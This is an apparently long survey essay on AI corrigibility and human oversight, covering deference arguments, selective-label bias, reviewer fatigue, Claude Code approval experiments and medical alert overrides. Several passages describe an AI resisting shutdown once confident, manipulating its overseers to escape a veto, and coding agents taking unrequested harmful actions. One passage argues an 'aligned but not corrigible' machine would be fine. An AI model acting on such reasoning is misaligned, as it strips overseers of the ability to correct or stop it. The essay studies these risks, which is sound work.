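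Some mistakes in the model are less harmful. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot which picks the values that best explain a person's orders behaves the same way however reliable it assumes the person to be. The behavior of the robot that would be best if its model were correct does depend on this assumption. The simpler robot also suits their test for a faulty model, in which it obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if it can't. The robot with this check did better than one without it when the model left out relevant considerations, and just as well when the model was complete.

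Carey argues that to stay correctable whatever mistake its designers had made, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so the designers would need approximations, which could also contain mistakes.

### Should deference end?

One reply to the argument from fully updated deference accepts all four steps but denies that the result is bad. If a machine has learned what people want, and can achieve it better than they could without it, switching it off is a mistake by those people's own standards. Designers who think a self-driving car should ignore a toddler's veto have already accepted this in a small way. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a machine "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks that would be fine, if designers could first solve the other problems with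 building it. The commenter adds that the machine's knowledge needn't be perfect, since a household robot can be useful without working out the ideal cleaning schedule.

On this view, a harmful refusal to shut down must come from some other fault. The machine's starting beliefs may have given no probability to what people actually want, or it may have reasoned badly from good evidence. A very capable machine could have such faults, since developers may select more for results than for accurate beliefs. But a machine with a fixed goal can have them too, so they are not a particular objection to a machine that is uncertain about its goal.

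This reply does not cover the cases an off switch is for. Learning values may well be easier than writing them down, but if the machine's method of learning them is wrong, its initial uncertainty only delays the point at which it stops accepting vetoes.

Even a machine with good values may have reason to evade a human veto. Clark considers a machine whose settled goal is the welfare of a whole population. It has no reason to harm people in general, but it might still serve its goal by manipulating the few who can override it. Suppose 100 overseers supervise a machine that serves 10 million people. Even if the manipulation destroyed the overseers' welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.001%. The manipulation would serve the machine's goal if escaping the veto raised total welfare by more than that. Clark's calculation assumes that welfare can be added across people, that only the overseers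 suffer, and that the machine places no value on the veto as a way to correct its mistakes.

### Whether the machine's model can be trusted

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument briefly in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell objected that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility. He said a sensibly designed machine would start with weak beliefs, act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

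Russell also questioned whether learning would lead a machine to resist being switched off. Staying on to keep observing is an action, and the machine may not know whether people would allow it, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If it is unsure, it has the usual reason to ask. If continued observation is certain to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it. This is a good answer for a machine that gives weight to such harms, but it again depends on the machine's model including them.

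They also disagreed about how much harm a slightly wrong model would do. Russell argued that if people got 99.9% of the utility a perfect machine would give them, they would probably still be far better off than with no machine. Yudkowsky expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write to end up far from human values, with disastrous results. Russell's figure measures the error by its consequences, but a small mistake in a formula can have large consequences. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign made a loss of 50 look like a gain.

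The dispute is therefore over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can no longer correct. If that is impossible, a machine that stops deferring to people would be a sign that it had learned their values, but otherwise people would lose their veto when they most needed it.

Even a very confident machine can be corrected by enough independent vetoes. Take the careful reviewer described earlier, whose veto multiplies the odds that a recommendation is bad by 16. If a machine assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its plan being bad, five independent vetoes from reviewers like her would raise that probability to about 51%, because 16 to the fifth power is a little over a million. The hotel assistant needs fewer vetoes. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, her first refusal after the year of learning still leaves the booking with a small positive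 expected value, but a second, independent refusal makes it negative.

This recovery fails in three situations. If the machine gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, no number of vetoes can raise it. If it models all five reviewers as sharing the same misconception, the last four vetoes add little information. And if it has inferred that people object to good and bad plans of this kind equally often, even the first veto adds none. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it, so more observation may not expose that last mistake.

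The hotel example shows roughly how much doubt justifies asking. Suppose Alice errs 5% of the time and the assistant has narrowed its range to between −5 and 45. If that range is right, asking her loses about 0.8 on average. But if the learning went wrong and the true range is still −40 to 60, booking without asking loses 6.7 on average. The assistant should therefore keep asking if there is more than about a 10% chance that its learning failed this way. With a worse possible outcome, a much smaller chance would be enough.

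An assistant that shared this doubt would keep asking for the same reason its designers want it to. But the doubt is a belief, so the assistant may lose it as evidence accumulates, even if its method of interpreting that evidence is unsound. Designers can instead make deference independent of how much the machine has left to learn. Nayebi does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by making deference a separate objective that takes strict priority over the task.

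## What the record of vetoes leaves out

A machine that keeps accepting vetoes still has to learn from an incomplete record. Retraining on that record can make the machine worse even when every veto was sound.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a program recommends a drug for 1,000 patients. The drug would harm half of the 200 who look frail in a way their charts don't show, and 5% of the other 800. The doctors notice the frail patients and veto the drug for all 200. The hospital then has outcomes only for the 800 who took the drug. It harmed 40 of them, so it appears to harm 5% of patients. If everyone had taken it, it would have harmed 140, or 14%.

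The vetoes prevented 100 injuries, so those injuries don't appear in the data. A program that learns only from outcomes will underestimate the risk, and a manager who reads the same figures may decide that the drug no longer needs a doctor's check. Training the program on the vetoes as well would help only a little. The vetoes show that doctors sometimes refuse the drug, but not whether they were right, and the program still couldn't identify the patients who shouldn't get it, because frailty isn't in the charts.

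In machine learning, the recorded outcome of a case is called its label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data as selectively labelled when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that this is awkward for designers because their data come from the decision process they are trying to improve.

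The problem is worse when the person deciding has information that the program lacks, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Without further assumptions, the data may yield only a range of answers. In the drug example, 40 of the 800 treated patients came to harm. The drug might have harmed none of the other 200 if they had been treated, or all of them, so its overall rate of harm is between 4% and 24%. Treating ten times as many patients in the same way wouldn't narrow that range.

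### The bail study

The record of bail decisions has the same gap. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. If the judge chooses jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date, the only risk judges may consider under New York law. The researchers trained an algorithm on the released defendants and used it to predict the risk for everyone. The judges had already made their decisions, so they weren't vetoing the algorithm's advice. But jailing a defendant, like vetoing a recommendation, prevents anyone from observing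 what would have happened otherwise.

The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have known it and thought that jail was worse.

To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had applied a lower cutoff to the same measure of risk, all of its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

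The researchers then took the defendants the most lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well. This method is called contraction because it shrinks the released group step by step.

| Who chose the extra detentions | Increase in the share jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
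| The algorithm, matching the judges' result | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| The algorithm, jailing as many as the judges | 6.6 points | 20.1% |

Contraction can show only what would have happened if judges had jailed more people, because a jailed defendant can't miss a court date by fleeing. It can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. Judges also saw things that weren't in the data, such as a defendant's demeanour, which could bias these estimates. The researchers found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about this hidden information.

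A second algorithm was trained to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in the order it predicted worked better than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that judges mostly added errors when they departed from their usual pattern. If the same is true of vetoes, the surprising ones, which change the Bradley–Terry model's scores the most, are mostly mistakes. But a short bail hearing reveals less than a medical examination, so doctors' unusual decisions may deserve more trust.

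A hospital could use the same design to check its own vetoes. If it assigned similar patients to strict and lenient doctors more or less at random, the lenient doctors' results would show how the recommendations that only the strict doctors veto would have turned out on average. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between decision-makers to train a program as well as evaluate one.

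The comparison gives no information about recommendations that every doctor vetoes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in those missing outcomes by assuming the experts were right. This is reasonable if their agreement comes from expertise, as it does with the frail patients. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, the program will learn the mistake and treat it as an observed fact.

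### Recommendations that never return

A program that learns from vetoes may stop making a recommendation altogether. Nobody can then veto or approve it, so the program gets no further evidence about it. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem.

In one example, an organization has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians veto the program's referrals, and the program learns to recommend fewer. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but the record shows only that their condition declined, not that a referral might have helped. Meanwhile, the reward model is internally consistent, vetoes are rare and the estimates of clinicians' capability have settled, so all the usual signs suggest success.

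Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, warn that reviewers' errors can steer a recommender system towards poor options and then compound. Their short position paper includes no experiment, but it cites a study in which human overseers were right only about half the time, mainly because they followed their organization's goals.

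A good recommendation can also disappear because of one bad month. Suppose a program makes a certain recommendation in 1,000 cases a month, and people normally veto it 20% of the time. At the end of each month, the program retires any recommendation that people vetoed in more than half of its latest 1,000 showings. Then a ward runs short of staff, people often don't have time to do what the program recommends, and the veto rate reaches 60%, so the program retires the recommendation. A month later the ward is fully staffed and people would accept the recommendation 80% of the time, but the program no longer shows it, so its latest 1,000 showings will always be those from the bad month.

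The designers could instead keep showing retired recommendations in a random 2% of cases, which here means 20 a month. Suppose each showing takes up time worth 1 point, and accepting the recommendation gains 10 points if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. Retiring this good recommendation then loses

1,000 × (0.8 × 10 − 1) = 7,000 points a month.

If the recommendation were bad and people vetoed it 80% of the time, showing it in 2% of cases would cost

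20 × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 60 points a month.

Testing a bad recommendation for a year therefore loses about a tenth as much as going one month without a good one. Testing the good recommendation causes no net loss, since each showing gains 7 points on average.

Recovery is slow if the program keeps using its latest 1,000 showings. Each new showing replaces one from the bad month, and 250 new showings bring the veto rate down from 60% to 50%. At 20 showings a month, the recommendation returns after 13 months.

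Counting only the new showings is much faster. After one month, the chance that people have vetoed a good recommendation more than 10 times out of 20 is below 0.1%. But a recommendation they would veto 60% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing the same test by luck. Waiting three months reduces that to about 7%. Showing a recommendation in 2% of cases is too little if it is rare. One that applies to 50 cases a month would be shown once a month, so 20 showings would take 20 months.

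These tests wouldn't solve the problem in the cardiology example, because the same clinicians, with the same training, would veto the referrals again. Singh and colleagues therefore also recommend comparing the program with medical guidelines and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

A similar gap appears when a machine chooses which cases to show to people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to pass a language model's questions to human experts. The experts' feedback arrives late, and only for the questions the system sent them. The paper also describes work by Lykouris and Weng (2025), whose program decides which cases join a queue for human review, much as a content moderation system does. In such systems, asking a person helps with future cases as well as the current one, so a rule like LookOut's, which considers only the current case, will ask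 too rarely.

### Predictions that change the next data set

Even a complete record of outcomes would describe people who were responding to the program. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

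They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. Ordinary retraining takes the data produced by the current model and finds the settings that fit those data best. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that it would itself produce. That average error is the *performative risk*,

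PR(θ) = E[loss(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ).

A version of their coin-flip example shows the difference. Suppose a program tells nurses what percentage of their colleagues it expects to accept a recommendation. If it shows 50%, 60% of nurses accept, and each extra 10 points in the displayed figure raises acceptance by 3 points. A program trained on the original 60% shows 60%, and 63% accept. After retraining it shows 63%, and 63.9% accept. With further retraining, the figure settles at about 64.3%, where the prediction matches the share of nurses who accept.

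That model is stable, but it doesn't have the lowest average squared error. Its error is about 0.230 when it shows 64.3%, compared with about 0.225 for a program that shows 75%. Only 67.5% of nurses accept when shown 75%, so the displayed figure is further from the actual acceptance rate, but the error is lower because the nurses have become easier to predict. The error measures only how well the program predicts nurses, not whether the recommendation is good for patients.

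Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also showed that stable and optimal models are close when that response is weak. With a stronger response, retraining can still reach a stable model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where the stable model has the highest performative risk of all available models. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, because a stable model already fits the data it produces as well as possible.

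*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it, even though decisions based on it harm some of those patients. Suppose a model predicts that people with a certain tumour will do badly. Doctors then withhold a treatment that would have helped, so the patients do badly and the prediction looks correct. The same can happen when a program stops recommending a treatment. If clinicians stop offering it as a result, the next data set will contain fewer patients whom it helped.

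### Three explanations for a falling veto rate

Singh and colleagues hope that vetoes will become rarer as the program learns the judgement behind them. But a falling veto rate can also mean that the program makes fewer difficult recommendations or that reviewers pay less attention.

Take the careful reviewer from the earlier example, who vetoes 80% of the 100 bad recommendations in every 1,000 and 5% of the good ones. Her veto rate could fall from 12.5% to 6.5% in any of these ways:

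- **Better recommendations.** The program improves until only 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are bad.
- **Narrower recommendations.** The program stops making recommendations in 200 difficult cases, where 84 were bad and 116 were good.
- **Less attention.** The program doesn't change, but the reviewer reads only 52% of the recommendations and approves the rest unread.

| | Recommendations | Veto rate | Bad ones approved | Good ones no longer made |
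|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 12.5% | 20 | 0 |
| Better recommendations | 1,000 | 6.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Narrower recommendations | 800 | 6.5% | 3 | 116 |
| Less attention | 1,000 | 6.5% | 58 | 0 |

A log of vetoes contains only the first two columns of figures. A drop in the number of recommendations may be a sign of narrowing, but the number also drops when fewer patients arrive or when the program rightly stops making bad recommendations.

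To tell these explanations apart, the hospital needs independent experts to review a random sample of cases, including those in which the program recommended nothing. The experts should decide what they would have recommended before they see what the program and the reviewer did. In a sample of 200 of the 1,000 cases, they can expect to find about one bad recommendation that the reviewer approved if the program has improved, and about 12 if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If the program has narrowed its recommendations, they can expect to find about 23 cases where a good recommendation is missing.

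This works only if the experts can recognize a good recommendation. Experts trained in the same organization as the clinicians who avoid cardiology referrals might not notice when a referral is missing. Outside experts or patients' outcomes would be a better check, though a treatment that every clinician vetoes has no outcomes to examine.

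## Whether people keep vetoing well as machines improve

Checks on a random sample of cases can reveal that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but not why. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples mainly from industrial plants to argue that automation itself can make people worse at overseeing it. Engineers automate a job because they think a computer will do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer's work. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear how the operator could know which of the computer's decisions to accept. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, so the hardest part of the work falls to someone with little recent practice.

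People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), define *misuse* as over-reliance on automation. The opposite problem is *disuse*, or under-use (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, *A Framework of Automation Use*, 2001). Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. For a reviewer, misuse means approving too much, and disuse means vetoing too much.

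### Bias, vigilance and skill

A reviewer may approve too much because of automation bias, loss of vigilance or loss of skill.

*Automation bias*, or accepting a machine's output without checking it, leads to two kinds of error, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which Skitka and colleagues gave some people an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. These people missed 41% of the problems the aid didn't flag, while people without an aid missed 3%.

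People make commission errors, meaning they follow wrong recommendations, even on tasks they can do well. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and tell similar-looking animals apart. Participants made these errors on tasks they usually got right, even when they could see that the system's confidence in its answer was low. Telling them about the system's design, training data, accuracy or individual predictions made them more likely to follow its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

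*Loss of vigilance* is a decline in attention during a long watch in which little happens. Citing experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Loss of skill* is a decline in ability through lack of practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice may overshoot repeatedly. Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people remember knowledge they use and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators wouldn't have.

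The remedies differ too. A reviewer with automation bias should do better if she has to decide before seeing the recommendation, and one whose attention has faded should do better after a break. Neither change will help a reviewer who can no longer recognize a bad recommendation.

### When errors become rare

Vetoes can become less accurate even if the reviewer doesn't change. When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the careful reviewer who vetoes 80% of bad recommendations and 5% of good ones goes from being right in 64% of vetoes to being right in about 14%.

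| Bad recommendations per 1,000 | Correct vetoes | Wrong vetoes | Share of vetoes that are correct | Bad recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | About 50 | 14% | 2 |

She still tells good recommendations from bad ones as well as before, but most of her vetoes now block good recommendations. At the machine's original error rate, her vetoes do more good than harm if letting a bad recommendation through does more than 0.56 times as much damage as vetoing a good one. After the machine improves, it has to do more than six times as much. To keep 64% of her vetoes correct, she would have to cut her wrong vetoes from 5% of good recommendations to about 0.45%, while still catching the same share of bad ones.

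As a machine makes fewer errors, the person checking its recommendations will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search cluttered images, much as airport screeners search X-rays of luggage. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did.

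Some of this change may be reasonable. In a standard model of detection, the reviewer forms an impression of how bad each recommendation is and vetoes it if that impression passes a threshold. When bad recommendations become rarer, it makes sense for her to demand stronger evidence before vetoing one. Suppose her impressions of good and bad recommendations follow normal distributions with the same spread. If she raises her threshold until she vetoes only 1.3% of good recommendations, she will catch 60% of bad ones instead of 80%.

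When 10 in every 1,000 recommendations are bad, she now makes 6 correct vetoes and about 13 wrong ones. She approves two more bad recommendations than before but stops about 37 fewer good ones. This is an improvement unless approving a bad recommendation does more than about 18 times as much harm as a needless veto. The higher threshold might therefore be sensible for changes to a web page's layout but dangerous for drugs that can kill.

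A program that learns from her vetoes has to allow for the change in the error rate. If it still assumes that 64% of her vetoes are correct when the true figure is 14%, it will learn mainly from her mistakes.

### Approving an AI agent's work

Coding agents, which write and run software with little guidance, have produced a large record of human approvals. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

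A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which checks commands without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

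The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. Those who had seen many requests may also have worked differently from those who had seen few. And Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default in place of step-by-step approval. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so people could do much better than that and still be poor reviewers.

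Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because Anthropic didn't assign users to the two groups at random.

Many users had already stopped approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to letting the machine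 act unless someone stops it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reprinted by The Greek Courier, describes trust building up gradually. It adds that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to give the agent more independence once they know what it can do. Experienced users' higher interruption rate suggests that they hadn't stopped watching altogether, but it doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

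People who review finished code from AI agents also approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' changes also didn't get smaller.

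Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming habituated, partly because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so we can't tell from their results whether the change in reviewers' behavior was a mistake.

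### Colonoscopy without AI

The coding studies don't measure how well people would do the job alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure this for doctors who look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths during the examination. The doctor must then dismiss false marks and notice any growths the AI missed, which takes much the same skill as examining a patient without AI.

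Four Polish centres introduced an AI program for colonoscopies in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

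With the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials that compared the same doctors with and without AI may have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

But AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said this extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The detection rate fell most at the centre where it had been highest, which could partly reflect an unusually good period before AI was introduced. The average number of advanced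 adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to a loss of attention than of skill. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, skill reallocation. Doctors may practise a task less when a tool does it reliably and spend more effort on other parts of the examination. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

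In a reply published with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three of the study's researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for trials. For now, the study gives good reason to check whether doctors are losing skill, but it doesn't show that they are.

### When people catch the machine's mistakes

The best evidence that people can override a machine well comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the program labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

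A technical fault then caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording them as zero. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare them with those the workers had seen. Setting up such an experiment on purpose would have been unethical. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction.

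The workers used the scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the program arrived, but among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. But they didn't follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

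Later visits to the families suggest that the workers had noticed real problems. Among the reports in this range that were investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have had the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They treated these reports much like others, except near the top of the scale. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34% of all reports with the label. So the workers avoided omission errors more clearly than commission errors. Declining to investigate was fairly weak evidence that the label was wrong, partly because workers could have other good reasons to decline, such as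 a recent investigation of the same family.

The study is limited because it compares workers' decisions mainly with the score the program should have displayed, which could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety, and because many of the miscalculations were small. But its subjects were trained people making serious decisions in their normal jobs, so it is better evidence about such work than an online experiment.

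De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. The program displayed a score without an explanation, so they had no convenient summary to rely on instead of checking the original data. They had also learned the job before the program arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues weren't sure that workers hired later would do as well, a doubt that Bainbridge's argument supports.

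The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the right information was available in another system. A programmer who sees a single command in a permission request has much less information to judge it by.

### Learning to think like the algorithm

Independent information helps only if people keep forming independent judgements. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested how advice affects those judgements. They asked 1,096 online workers to each assess 50 criminal defendants and estimate the risk that each defendant would break the conditions of release before trial. One group received no advice. Another first estimated each defendant's risk, then always saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. A third group saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second program predicted that it would improve theirs.

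People learned from the advice. The initial estimates of people who received no advice were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52% of cases, compared with 58% for people who always saw advice and 62% for those who saw it selectively. But the improvement was weak when Noti and Chen compared the initial estimates directly with what the defendants had done.

The participants also began to imitate the algorithm. Noti and Chen measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence between people's initial estimates and the algorithm's was 0.92 without advice, 0.47 with selective advice and 0.32 with constant advice. For example, the algorithm never put a defendant's risk at 0%. People without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate in those cases than on average. People who always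 saw the algorithm's advice almost stopped giving that answer, while those with selective advice gave it in 11.0% of cases.

This imitation can weaken a veto even if the person stays alert. Suppose the careful reviewer would normally catch 8 of a machine's 10 bad recommendations, but has picked up the bias that produced 4 of those 8. She will now catch only the other 4. She may also receive a higher capability rating, because the method that Singh and colleagues use to estimate clinicians' capability rates people highly when the program predicts their decisions well, and she has become easier to predict.

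Selective advice reduced the imitation and led to better final estimates than constant advice, but people also adopted the advice outright more often. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, people who saw it selectively switched to that exact estimate 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always saw it. The figure was 68% even for a group that received advice at random times, so people seem to follow rare advice more readily whether or not it is well chosen, though Noti and Chen couldn't isolate the cause. The participants were ordinary online workers, and experienced judges might hold on to their own judgement more firmly.

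### Do oversight rules ask too much?

Many laws and policies are based on the assumption that an algorithm is safer if a person can overrule it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and argued in 2022 that such rules depend on people doing something they can't do reliably. As *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarizes his argument, low-level oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts the blame for accidents to the person who clicked "confirm". Green thought the rules could even do harm by making governments more comfortable with faulty algorithms. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that people can oversee it as intended.

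The child-welfare study is the clearest counterexample to a strong version of this argument, since workers there corrected many of the program's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should let people contradict a machine and help them notice when it is wrong, which is compatible with Green's proposal. The Allegheny workers had the calls, the original records and experience of doing the job without the program. An agency could check whether its own staff have each of these before relying on them to catch errors.

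Another answer is to ask people to review fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, a higher rate than for single commands. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* takes this as a sign that people are good at judging the overall direction of a task. But users might reject a plan because they want a different feature, and still overlook a dangerous step in it. Anthropic would need to repeat its experiment with faults hidden in plans to find out whether users notice them.

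Designers can also give routine monitoring to a second machine, as Anthropic did. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, but she asked who would notice when the alarm system wasn't working. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about one in twenty of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She thought it would be a mistake to fake machine failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Planted test cases can avoid this if they test the reviewer without making the machine look worse. Practice takes time away from other work, and a company that installed a machine to save labour may be reluctant to pay for it. Bainbridge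 considered it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

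## Medical alerts and triage

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on what people's vetoes mean, because hospitals have recorded overrides for more than twenty years. When a doctor dismisses a drug warning, the prescription normally goes ahead, so the veto works as a command for that patient. The hospital may later treat the dismissal as evidence that the warning was faulty, or it may see dismissals as a nuisance and show fewer warnings.

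### How often doctors override alerts

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) puts the override rate for drug-interaction warnings consistently above 90%.

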